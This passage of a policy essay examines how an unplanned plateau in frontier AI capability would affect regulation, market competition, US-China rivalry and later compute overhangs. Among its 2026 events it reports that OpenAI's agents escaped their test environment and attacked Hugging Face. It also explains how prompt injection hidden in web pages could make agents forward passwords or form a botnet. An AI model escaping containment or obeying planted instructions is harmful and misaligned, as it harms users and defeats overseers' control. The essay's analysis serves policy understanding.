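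The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI limit how quickly capabilities grow. It therefore covers much of the legislation Amodei proposed in November, which addressed risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI improving itself and the overall pace of the frontier.

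Most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress had passed it in December 2026, they would apply from mid-2028. Over those 18 months, METR's measure would have grown almost sixfold at its older, slower rate. In a plateau, the provisions would take effect while the models were still roughly those that Congress had debated.

Officials can act much faster without a new law. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw Claude Fable and Mythos, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* Amazon researchers had got Fable to disclose flaws in some software. CAISI had reportedly tested the model before its release, and nobody had told Anthropic to hold it back. An independent security expert thought the findings were not a big deal, but officials disagreed and imposed export controls. Anthropic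 and the White House began to develop common benchmarks for judging how serious a jailbreak is only after that. A plateau would give officials time to agree on how to decide whether to act before the next emergency.

### Why a plateau could breed complacency

Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, argues in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* (2024) that governments would probably waste a plateau. He expects that politicians would see fewer striking advances and fewer new ways for AI to cause harm, and so feel relieved and lose interest in regulation. Companies would also press them to loosen existing rules, arguing that this would help end the stall.

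A plateau could also make earlier warnings seem wrong. Suppose experts tell a legislature in 2027 that AI will help terrorists make biological weapons by 2029, and progress then stalls. In 2029 the legislators may conclude that the experts were wrong about the danger, when they were wrong only about the date. Leicht compares this to the boy who cried wolf. Politicians would come to distrust the experts as well as their proposals, and might ignore a new and better-founded warning.

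How much this matters depends on how long the distrust lasts. Suppose that a dangerous capability is *R* months of progress away when the frontier stalls for *D* months. Officials, like defenders, then have *D* + *R* months to prepare, but they may work more slowly. If *a* is their pace during the stall and *b* their pace afterwards, both as fractions of their normal pace, the stall gains them

*aD* − (1 − *b*)*R*

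months of normal work. With a two-year stall and officials working at half their normal pace, the gain is 12 months, provided they return to full speed when progress resumes. If they stay at half speed for another two years because they no longer believe the experts, they lose those 12 months again and the stall has gained them nothing.

If governments simply lose interest, a plateau therefore has less benefit, but it does not leave them worse prepared. They would be worse prepared only if they repealed existing protections, which would make *a* negative, or stayed distrustful long after progress resumed.

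### What happened after GPT-5

The closest recent test of Leicht's argument is the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. People had waited more than two years for a successor to GPT-4, but Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* found that it performed about as well as o3 and ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI had already released. The launch also went badly, with many users complaining about usage limits and a faulty router, the program that decides which version of the model answers a question.

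GPT-5's launch is a useful test of how officials react when they think progress has slowed, although there was no real plateau. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* points out that the model fitted METR's trend exactly. OpenAI also had not trained it with vastly more compute than its predecessors.

Some reacted much as Leicht had predicted. Within days, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", according to *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025). Sacks argued that the leading models were getting similar scores, so no single system was pulling far ahead of the rest. He called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most tasks.

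The mood spread beyond the White House. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, quotes a policy specialist whom many people in Washington had asked what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure", although he didn't think it was one. Companies also changed how they talked. In January 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by August he was saying the term wasn't useful, according to Goldman (2025) in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*.

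It is much harder to find a policy that changed because of GPT-5. The *Financial Times* reported analysts' view that Washington no longer considered AGI a risk and had switched its focus to making American chips and models dominant worldwide. Mowshowitz objects that the administration had already been pursuing this goal for months, so GPT-5 can't have caused the switch. The dates support him, since the White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July, two weeks before GPT-5, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The plan already called for removing regulations, although AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* notes that it also prioritised model evaluations and biosecurity.

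Later decisions were mixed. In August the Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, urged California's governor to oppose SB 53, a bill that requires frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI suggested that the state treat the company as compliant because it had signed the EU's code of practice. The governor still signed the bill in September.

In December President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, and New York's governor proposed replacing the text of that state's AI safety bill with that of SB 53. But Transformer reported that Congress left a ban on state AI laws out of its annual defence bill the same month. Supporters had also failed to pass a ban in July, before GPT-5 came out.

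Factors other than GPT-5 can explain the Digital Omnibus, which came three months after the model's release. The standards were late, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* connects the amendments to the Commission's existing aim of making Europe more competitive.

A disappointing model can also lead people to want more regulation. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI*, a commentator who had never expected to support more rules wanted Congress to hold companies legally accountable for exaggerated promises about AI. Such a law would protect investors and customers but do little to prevent a catastrophe.

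The episode is therefore good evidence that officials quickly become less worried when progress seems to slow, but there is no clear sign that this changed policy. The impression of a slowdown also had only a few months to have any effect, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both released stronger models by December 2025. In a real plateau, each new model would disappoint, and people like Sacks would have better evidence for their view.

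### What happened when progress was fast

If slow progress makes governments complacent, fast progress should make them act. They did more in 2026 than in 2025, but most of their measures were voluntary.

In July more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories, who included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, did not want an immediate pause, but they wanted governments to have the option later (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement.

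Leaders in Washington were less alarmed. In mid-September, two months after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Trump called the danger a "hoax", and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said AI companies could regulate themselves. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that neither party had agreed on a legislative plan. The bills under discussion ranged from a government testing programme to a compulsory "kill switch" for powerful models.

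Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Developers monitor their models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees all three. The companies also agreed that their models should not break into other systems.

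The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. The administration has since made part of it more concrete by giving frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

International steps were similarly modest. In September the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States,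 China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Comparing these two years can't show that faster progress caused the stronger response, because too much else changed. Serious incidents occurred in 2026, and the companies' own leaders joined those raising the alarm. The November midterm elections also gave politicians a reason to take positions on AI. Any of these might have produced the accord or the new bills without faster progress.

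The comparison does show that rapid progress isn't enough to produce binding rules. The White House's proposed framework for 2026 still called for no new regulators and for federal law to override state AI laws, according to AGORA's summary, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. Sacks's opposition to regulation also didn't depend on a plateau. In August 2025 he took apparently slow progress as proof that AI was under control, and in September 2026, after months of incidents, he was satisfied that companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

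It would help to know whether officials were responding to faster progress or to incidents, because a plateau would stop only the faster progress. Criminals would still get better open-weight models, so cyberattacks like those of autumn 2026 would probably continue or grow. In a 2026 interview with Leicht, the newsletter ChinaTalk attributed the surge of public attention partly to open-weight releases and protests against data centres, both of which could continue during a plateau. Leicht's expectation of fewer alarming events may therefore not hold for misuse.

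He is more likely to be right about loss of control. Developers would have time to fix the failures they knew about, and no next generation of models would introduce new ones. The employees' statement responded to the prospect that AI would soon automate AI research. That prospect would seem remote in a plateau, so the companies might lose interest in tools for pacing AI development just when they had time to build them. Governments could pass laws against AI-assisted crime but neglect loss of control, which would become a danger again when progress resumed.

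### What a slower target makes possible

Even a government with limited interest in AI could get more done during a plateau, because its work would stay relevant for longer. Suppose a standards body takes two years to agree on how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and a new generation of models appears every six months. The standard will be four generations out of date when it comes out. If the frontier stalls for those two years, the standard will still fit the models companies are selling when it comes out.

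Leicht has described AI as a moving target, the title of his July 2025 essay in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, on why governments might not be ready to regulate AI comprehensively. A plateau would remove one of the main reasons for waiting. Regulators could see which harms occurred with a given generation of models, and which companies' safeguards had worked, before making those safeguards compulsory for everyone.

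A standard written for the models available during a plateau could fail when progress resumes. Leicht warns that a new approach to building AI could bring different risks. A rule that lists specific test questions would soon be out of date. Rules about how companies must behave, such as a duty to report serious incidents or to let outside auditors in before a release, would last longer because they don't depend on how a model works. The auditors would still have to learn what to look for in a new model.

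Time would also help with verification, which means checking that companies and countries keep their promises. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the frontier deliberately. To enforce a limit on training, inspectors would need a reliable way to find out what a large data centre is being used for without learning the owner's commercial or military secrets. Engineers have to build and test such methods, and rival governments have to trust them, which is difficult to do in a few months during an emergency. It is a separate question whether rivals would be more willing to agree if their models were equally good.

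None of this work requires a comprehensive law. CAISI and AISI already test models, and standards bodies can keep meeting without political attention. Public attention may even hinder this work. In 2026 Leicht warned advocates against trying to make AI a prominent political issue, which he called "a volatility-raising play", according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. If a quiet plateau kept AI out of party politics, specialists might agree more easily on technical rules, though they would have less power to make companies follow them.

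### Building capacity before a plateau

Leicht's first recommendation for avoiding complacency is that advocates stop overstating how fast AI will progress and say openly that a plateau is possible. If experts told legislators that a capability would probably arrive in two to ten years, and it hadn't arrived after three, they would lose much less credibility than if they had promised it in two.

The other is to build governments' capacity. Leicht wants regulators to have the expertise, access and tools to follow AI for themselves, with support from research organisations, nonprofits and companies that evaluate models. A team that can test any new model is useful whether progress is fast, slow or uneven, whereas a rule written for one forecast may be useless if the forecast is wrong.

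Such a team could also tell whether capability had really plateaued or developers were only keeping their best models in-house. The SAFE AI Act would place evaluators inside companies, where they would test models before internal use as well as before release.

Some of this capacity already exists. The Digital Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules but expanded the powers of the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The office now has sole responsibility for AI systems built on such a model when the same corporate group develops both. Its staff could keep learning about these systems during a stall, even if legislators did nothing.

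But expertise helps little if decision-makers ignore it. Although CAISI had tested Fable before its release, a warning from Amazon's chief executive led officials into a hurried confrontation days later. Legislators can reduce this problem by deciding in advance who judges a model and what evidence is enough to stop its release.

A government that has lost interest in AI may also cut funding for the teams that monitor it. Rebuilding them could take years, since experienced evaluators would have found other jobs. Governments would therefore have to create these teams and secure several years of funding before a plateau began, while AI still seemed urgent.

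## Where competition goes when models stop improving

Companies that sell AI would keep competing during a plateau, even if politicians lost interest in it. A developer that could no longer attract customers with a more capable model would offer a lower price, a better product or an agent that does more by itself. Countries could no longer race to build the best model, but they could still compete in chips, robots and weapons. Most of this competition would be ordinary, but some of it could lead to a catastrophe even without more capable models.

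Raffel's *When will language models be good enough?* compares language models to supersonic airliners. Engineers could build the airliners, but halving the time of a transatlantic flight wasn't worth the extra cost and noise. Airlines kept competing on fares and routes instead of speed.

### Price and the money for safety

Training a frontier model is expensive, but using it to answer a question is cheap. Some economists therefore warn that AI may be a natural monopoly, an industry in which one supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. Goldstein and Salib (2026) disagree in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. If several developers survived a plateau with equally good models, each could attract customers by cutting its price to just above the cost of answering. That would leave little money for training or research.

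Price already matters to buyers. DeLong's *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI* relays an analysis of Epoch AI's capabilities index, in which the best model's lead over a model at the 90th percentile fell from 26 per cent to 6 per cent. Kedrosky expects price to become the main difference between models. The percentages probably exaggerate how much the lead has shrunk, because scores have risen and the same gap in points is a smaller percentage of a higher score. A ten-point gap is 10 per cent of 100 but less than 7 per cent of 150.

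Customers' actual usage is better evidence. Tunguz reports in *Racing to Sustain Jevons' Paradox* that on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models from many companies, a year-old open-weight model from OpenAI gets 36 per cent as much use as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. OpenRouter's customers probably care more about price than most, but many of them clearly don't need the best model.

Lower prices would help attackers too, though the effect of a price war would be limited. A developer that charges twice what it costs to run a model can halve its price only once before it starts losing money, while better chips and algorithms cut the running cost at least fourfold every year. Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers don't pay a developer's markup.

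A price war would be more dangerous for safety budgets. Suppose a developer charges $100 for work that costs it $60. If competition lowers the price by a quarter, its margin falls from $40 to $15, a drop of more than 60 per cent. Customers notice slow answers at once, but they may never notice cuts to the staff who look for misuse.

A plateau would also save developers money. Raffel cites Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of training frontier models rises about fivefold a year. If models hit a technical ceiling, a company that spent $1 billion on its last training run would have no reason to spend $5 billion on the next. But safety teams would have to compete for the savings. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post in favour of pacing, expresses the worry that competition and debt drive the two leading companies. According to 龙, in *AI热潮的终局，是19世纪铁路泡沫？* ("Will the AI boom end like the 19th-century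 railway bubble?"), the technology analyst Ben Thompson has warned that AI infrastructure takes years to earn revenue, and that technology companies have already gone from spending their own cash to borrowing and selling shares.

Thinner profit margins would raise catastrophic risk only if companies cut spending on the work that detects misuse or misaligned models. A law that made every developer pay for the same audits would help prevent such cuts, because no company could then undercut the others by skipping the audits.

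### Products built on unused capability

Developers could also improve their products without improving the model. Thompson explains in *Agents Over Bubbles* that an AI agent needs a harness, the software that controls the model. The harness might give the model files to work on and tools to use. Tunguz reports a test in which the company Endor Labs ran the same two models in different harnesses in the same week and measured the percentage of programming tasks on which the code worked.

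| Model | In its developer's own harness | In Cursor's harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61.5 | 87.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.2 | 91.1 |

GPT-5.5 and Opus were 25.7 points apart in their developers' harnesses but only 3.9 points apart in the harness of Cursor, a coding tool. Someone using GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's harness would have gained exactly as much by moving to Cursor's harness as by switching to Opus in Anthropic's. This is only one test of one kind of work, but it suggests that AI products could keep getting noticeably better for some time after the models stopped improving, and criminals could improve their tools in the same way.

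*Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) argues that the laboratories would gain commercially from slower progress. Their models have improved so fast that they can do more than existing products make use of, a gap known as a "capability overhang". Slower progress would give the laboratories time to turn this unused capability into products they can sell.

They may need that time. In March 2026 Thompson expected Anthropic and OpenAI to become very profitable, because a good agent seemed to depend on a model and a harness from the same company. By September he was less sure. He had built a harness himself, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told him that Microsoft would use a single harness with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Nadella also advises companies to keep their agents' memory and records independent of any one model, according to MBI Deep Dives' *Defending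 the Enterprise Castle from the Model Layer*. If companies follow this advice, a laboratory whose model is no better than its rivals' will find it hard to keep customers.

Albergotti (2026) similarly suggests in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, written for the news site Semafor, that spending billions on a race to build the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch.

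Anthropic had a commercial interest in a slowdown when Amodei called for one in September. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was ahead of its competitors, had two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. A slowdown that bound every company could help Anthropic keep its lead.

But a commercial motive doesn't refute a safety argument. A company that makes fire alarms profits from people's fear of fire, but the danger is still real. Thompson believes that concern about safety motivates the proposal, but he rejects it because he doubts anyone can foresee the future well enough to justify such limits. That is an objection to the safety argument itself, and it would be just as strong if Anthropic stood to lose money.

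Motives do matter when outsiders have to take a company's word for something, such as how dangerous an unreleased model is. The outside evaluators Amodei has agreed to admit could check claims like that, but they would not answer Karpf's main question, which is why Amodei should have any say in the pace, even if his concern is genuine.

If Thompson is right about unused capability, an unplanned plateau would hurt the laboratories' finances less than it might seem, because they would have new products to sell for years. They would therefore be less likely to cut safety research. Competition over products would also continue much as before. In the week after Amodei's essay, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced new applications for the financial industry (Rike and Buchanan 2026, *AI to ROI News & Analysis*).

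### Agents with more access

Manidis and Roberts (2026) argue in *The Commanding Heights* that new frontier models become commodities within months. They expect the most lasting wealth to go to whoever controls the positions AI must pass through to be useful. An agent that manages someone's email, purchases and appointments could hold such a position, and Thompson calls providing agents "tech's biggest prize".

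This competition has already begun. Thompson reports that OpenAI started forming a company in May 2026 to help customers use AI. On 8 September Meta launched Muse, an agent that keeps working after its user closes the app. It can send emails, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate for the user, according to eChai's *Founder Notes AI*. Amazon blocked it within about two weeks. In *The Battle for The Agentic Enterprise*, Shope thinks even the laboratories' prices are best understood as an attempt to win more of this market.

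Catastrophic risk depends far more on how much a company's agents may do without asking than on which company wins. Suppose two companies sell equally good agents, but only one company's agent asks for approval before every payment. Many customers will choose the agent that interrupts them less. Both companies might prefer a rule that all agents must ask, but without that rule, each gains by making its agent ask less often than its rival's.

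In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who says American laboratories feel locked into a prisoner's dilemma over the speed of AI research. Each would be safer if all slowed down, but none wants to slow down alone. A plateau would suspend that dilemma, but one about permissions could take its place.

New companies might take the most risks with agents. In *Autonomy and Innovation*, Thompson (2026) expects the same incentives that favour attackers over defenders to help start-ups and hold back established companies. A bank has a lot to lose if an agent deletes its records, while a start-up with few customers can more easily take that chance. If the start-up then grew quickly, the bank might feel it had to loosen its own rules.

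Even before the present contest, *Bits and Bobs 9/2/25* (2025) speculated that pressure not to look weak had led Anthropic to demonstrate a browser agent it considered unsafe. There is no evidence that this was the reason, but Anthropic did publish a high success rate for attacks on the agent.

Such attacks are possible because an agent that reads web pages may follow instructions it finds there. An attacker could hide an instruction in a page to forward the user's passwords. Meta limits how far an attack can spread by giving each Muse user a separate machine in the cloud, but an attacker who fools one agent could still use whatever access its owner has given it.

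Since millions of people would be using the same few models, one trick could work on many agents. If a hostile message reached 10 million agents and fooled one in a thousand, the attacker would control 10,000. The result would be a large fraud if those agents could only shop, but it might be the start of a botnet like the one Amodei fears if they could administer company networks.

Wider access would also make loss of control more likely. OpenAI's agents had to break out of their test environment before they could attack Hugging Face, but an agent that already runs a company's servers would not need to break out first. Even though models would be no better at causing harm during a plateau, their owners might give them increasingly important work.

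Experience with one generation of models would help people decide which work was safe to hand over, but it could also make them overconfident. If an agent does 3,000 jobs without causing harm, its owner can be about 95 per cent confident that it causes harm less than once in 1,000 jobs. At just under that rate, agents doing 10 million jobs a day would still cause harm almost 10,000 times a day. Of the commercial changes a plateau might bring, wider access for agents is the most likely to contribute to a catastrophe.

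### What countries would compete over

Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What?* that a country can lead in robotics, energy, autonomous weapons or the use of AI in ordinary institutions without having the best model. If Chinese and American models were equally good, these strengths would matter more.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have risen more by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, through their whole economy than by inventing it or dominating one new industry. In the late 19th century Germany was ahead in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this largely to American firms adopting machine tools and interchangeable parts in one industry after another. They could do so because American colleges trained large numbers of ordinary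 mechanical engineers.

This kind of change takes decades, so in Ding's view a two-year stall at the frontier would barely interrupt the competition that matters most. AI might spread faster than machine tools did. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) recounts that the web caught on quickly because many people already had computers and modems. Similarly, most people who might use an AI agent already have a phone. But a hospital that adopts AI still has to retrain its staff and reorganise their work.

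Ding has also argued that China is better at developing new technology than at spreading it. Robotics is an exception. According to the International Federation of Robotics, Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half the world's total and over eight times as many as American factories. China's government also made AI adoption a national goal in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025.

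Chinese models are spreading abroad too. Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, had three billion downloads in six months, according to *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026). Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use Qwen, because one company's servers may download the same model thousands of times.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China. If both countries had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many copies. Parrack suggests using them as workers across the economy and, if necessary, in the armed forces.

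Competition to build power stations or put robots into factories is mostly harmless, and much of it would make people better off. Competition over chips is more dangerous because Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, makes most of the advanced ones. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan if they thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence. A big American lead could look to China like "a closing window". A plateau would remove much of that fear. It would also make chips more valuable relative to models, but an invasion would be a bad way to get them because the fighting could easily destroy the factories. On balance, a plateau probably lowers the risk of a war over AI.

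Military use is the other dangerous area, because armed forces could put existing models into many more weapons without waiting for better ones. Anthropic has had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to The Decoder. Amodei's main concern about autonomous weapons is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button". To fire on a crowd today, a ruler needs soldiers who will obey, but with a fleet of armed drones he might need only a few operators.

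Speed is another danger. If one country let its weapons fire without human approval, its rival might feel forced to do the same, and a false alarm could then start a war before anyone had checked it. A plateau would give armed forces time to test a system thoroughly before using it, but if they feared falling behind, they might build more weapons in that time instead.

Bauschard points out that a good model is only a small part of a drone force. Someone also has to find the minerals, build the factories and train the units. If countries had equally good software, the one that could manufacture more drones would have the advantage, and China's lead in industrial robots suggests that it might not be the United States.

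### If China drew level

Amodei argues that American companies should not slow down by more than their lead over Chinese projects. If they did, China could pull ahead, take the alignment risks that American companies had slowed down to avoid, and use AI to dominate democracies militarily. Anthropic also holds that democracies must lead in AI to shape the rules for its use.

On this view, a lead lets developers be cautious without falling behind. If the American lead over China is about seven months, as Epoch AI estimates, a seven-month stall that did not slow China down would erase it, and American developers would have no extra time for safety work when progress resumed.

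Leavy rejects this argument because he thinks Amodei is too willing to give up America's lead. In Leavy's view, a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by publishing the open-weight models that everyone else builds on, and Amodei's plan would hurt America's chances of both. Collins (2026), in the TechRadar news article *Pacing The Frontier*, reports that President Trump also opposes a slowdown, because he wants to keep America's lead and believes that "whoever wins AI, wins".

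Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei never explains how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. The advantage would have to be specific, such as the ability to disable weapons that the other side can't protect. Bauschard also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that China's government could control it. This objection is a good reply to the fear of Chinese domination, but not to the fear that Chinese developers would be careless, because an AI that escaped from a Chinese laboratory would be dangerous to everyone.

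Parrack thinks the United States has room to go slower because its real advantage is in compute. One objection is that China might pool its chips in a single project while American companies kept theirs separate. But if four American companies divided the country's compute equally, each would still have more than twice as much as a project that used every AI chip in China. Parrack also considers the objection that export controls on chips could fail, which would shrink the advantage.

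Agreement might also be easier if America lost its lead. If the two countries froze their models while America was ahead, China would be accepting second place. Chinese leaders have already spoken out against "new historical injustices" in AI, according to *America First*, and a foreign ministry spokesman dismissed the September calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". If the models were equal, neither country would have to give up a lead, and during a plateau neither could expect to gain a decisive one soon by refusing to sign.

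China's progress in 2026 has not had such a calming effect so far. *AI is just software* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, two senior American officials threatened China over what they regarded as theft of intellectual property. Dean Ball of OpenAI urged the White House to stop American companies from using the model. But the frontier was moving fast at the time, so each new Chinese model could look like a step towards overtaking the United States. In a plateau, there would be less to fear from a rival that had caught up.

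The nuclear arms race gives some support to the idea that equality helps. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement to limit long-range missiles, SALT I, in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. But equality can't be essential, because the two had already agreed to ban most nuclear tests in 1963, when America was far ahead. John Strand, a security expert whom Collins quotes, concludes that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will do it too.

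SALT I limited the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, so the United States and the Soviet Union fitted their missiles with more warheads. An agreement that limited only the capability of AI models could similarly lead countries to put the models they already had into more weapons.

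## What happens when progress resumes

Rivals that became evenly matched during a plateau might not stay that way after it ends. A plateau ends when developers find a better method or get more of whatever they were short of. If computing power has built up by then (a compute overhang), frontier capability could rise much faster than it did before the plateau. A compute overhang differs from Thompson's capability overhang, which consists of abilities that models already have but products don't yet use.

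### How an overhang builds up

Suppose language models hit a technical ceiling and training bigger ones is no longer worthwhile. Chipmakers would still improve their chips, utilities would still build power stations and universities would still train engineers, partly for customers outside AI. If someone then found a new way to turn more compute into more capability, they could use existing data centres instead of waiting years for new ones. Leicht asks readers to imagine that developers had invented today's language models when compute was 100 times as cost-efficient. Capability would have risen much faster, and governments would have had much less time to respond.

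If, hypothetically, the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year through a three-year stall, a new method would start with eight times the compute that existed when the stall began. If investment collapsed and the stock stopped growing, the method would start with about the same compute as before the stall, or slightly less as old chips failed.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so eight times the compute would make research only about 2.8 times as fast. But developers could make the first large training run eight times as big, or run eight times as many copies of the finished model.

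Estimates of a realistic overhang vary widely. A commenter on the 2023 essay *Against “argument from overhang risk”* expected the effective compute of the largest training runs to grow 32,000-fold after a three-year pause, combining a 64-fold gain from better chips, another 64-fold from better algorithms and an eightfold rise in spending. The growth rates from Genewein and colleagues give about 1,400-fold over three years, or 90-fold if budgets stay flat. If budgets stay flat and the new method is too different to benefit from earlier algorithmic gains, better chips alone give about 3.4-fold.

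AI has already been through one overhang. Before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, factories were making nearly 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and the internet held vast amounts of text that nobody had yet used for training. Second Thoughts attributes much of the boom's speed to these stored-up resources and estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. But that growth took more than four years, so even a very large overhang may take years to use up. By spring 2026, developers had so little spare computing capacity that rents for four-year-old chips were rising.

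The LessWrong commenter gw suggests that a backlog of research and spare chips explains the recent jump in OpenAI's pretraining. If so, OpenAI may have had a smaller overhang of its own. This is a guess about one company, but it illustrates how a stall in one input could end abruptly.

During a plateau, chips would still be in use because customers would keep using the existing models. A developer with a new method would have to take chips from those customers or build more. Building takes time, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that bigger projects take longer to finish. The frontier might therefore jump when a developer first moved its chips to the new method, and then rise more slowly.

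Leicht also describes an adoption overhang. The many faults of early language models did little damage because few people relied on the models or gave them sensitive data. After a long plateau, companies would have built AI into much more of their work and given their agents more access. A single software update could then bring a stronger model, and any faults its testers had missed, to hospitals, banks and power companies.

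This could happen even after a funding collapse, since people can adopt existing models without anyone building new data centres. Customers could reduce the danger by keeping the old model for critical work until others had tried the new one. That would be easier after a long plateau, because they would know the old model's weaknesses well. But a company whose competitors had already switched might not want to wait.

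### Why a late breakthrough could be abrupt

The idea that delay makes progress more abrupt predates today's language models. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined a common forecast that cheap hardware as powerful as the human brain would soon lead to human-level AI. Many expected an intelligence explosion to follow.

According to Sandberg's summary of their argument, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Shulman and Sandberg looked at how strongly progress had depended on better hardware in fields such as chess, text processing and computer vision. They found that the link was often weak and that new software had often made a bigger difference. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but machine intelligence had improved far less. They inferred that progress in AI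 might depend on rare ideas that had to come one after another. If so, 10,000 researchers could not do in one year what 1,000 could do in ten.

If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the compute its developers can afford. They won't be able to run many copies, so an intelligence explosion can go only as fast as the supply of hardware grows. If ideas are the bottleneck, hardware will keep improving long after it is good enough for human-level AI. When someone finds the last missing idea, developers can run many copies at once, or much faster ones. Sandberg concludes that human-level AI will come gradually if it comes early and abruptly if it comes late.

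This reasoning predates the boom in deep learning, and compute has since mattered much more than the evidence of 2010 suggested. So far, progress has looked more like the gradual case. A technical ceiling would move the field into the sudden case, because developers would have plenty of chips but wouldn't know how to use them to make better models. Even then, the frontier would jump only if one new idea was enough. If developers needed ten and found one a year, the frontier could rise gradually however many chips they had.

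Sandberg wanted institutions, such as incentives to limit arms races, in place before a late breakthrough, but expected them to be very hard to maintain when the breakthrough seemed unlikely. Complacency during a plateau would make them even harder to maintain.

### What happened with other technologies

Jeffrey Heninger tested the idea on other technologies in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023). He looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress from 21 case studies and a database of 135 entries. He was looking for a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. To count as an overhang, the pause had to have an outside cause, such as a war or a ban, and the recovery had to come from better inputs, such as engines for vehicles.

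The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work. Engineers kept developing engines, including jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get a jet engine until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and over the next two years the record climbed almost back to its old trend before stalling again. Heninger points out that few people put serious money into the record. In a more important field, someone might have used a jet engine sooner.

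He found no other clear case. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which would be surprising if alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper, though he could find no good data on costs. In a later discussion, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, he found something similar in the growth of the US Navy between the world wars, but not in the navies of the other great powers, and the size of a navy depends mainly on international politics.

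Heninger suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. After scientists agreed to suspend experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, for example, strict guidelines replaced the suspension. A ban also drives away investors and talented people, and talent is slow to return. Finally, companies that make the inputs lose a customer, so the inputs improve more slowly.

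This is fairly good evidence against a large overhang after deliberate pacing, but weaker evidence about an unplanned plateau, because Heninger excluded pauses with technical causes. Two of the cases he excluded are the most relevant to such a plateau. The capacity of optical cables followed a trend, paused, and then grew rapidly until it caught up with the trend. Most new generations of cable needed one significant design change, but the fourth needed three at once, so it came late and brought a bigger improvement. Particle accelerators also improved in bursts as physicists found new designs.

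In both cases, better designs explain the bursts without any stockpile of inputs. The cases suggest that a technical stall can end suddenly, but not that unused chips would speed up AI's recovery. There are also only two of them, and Heninger notes that progress in a technology sometimes stops.

### Which stalls leave an overhang

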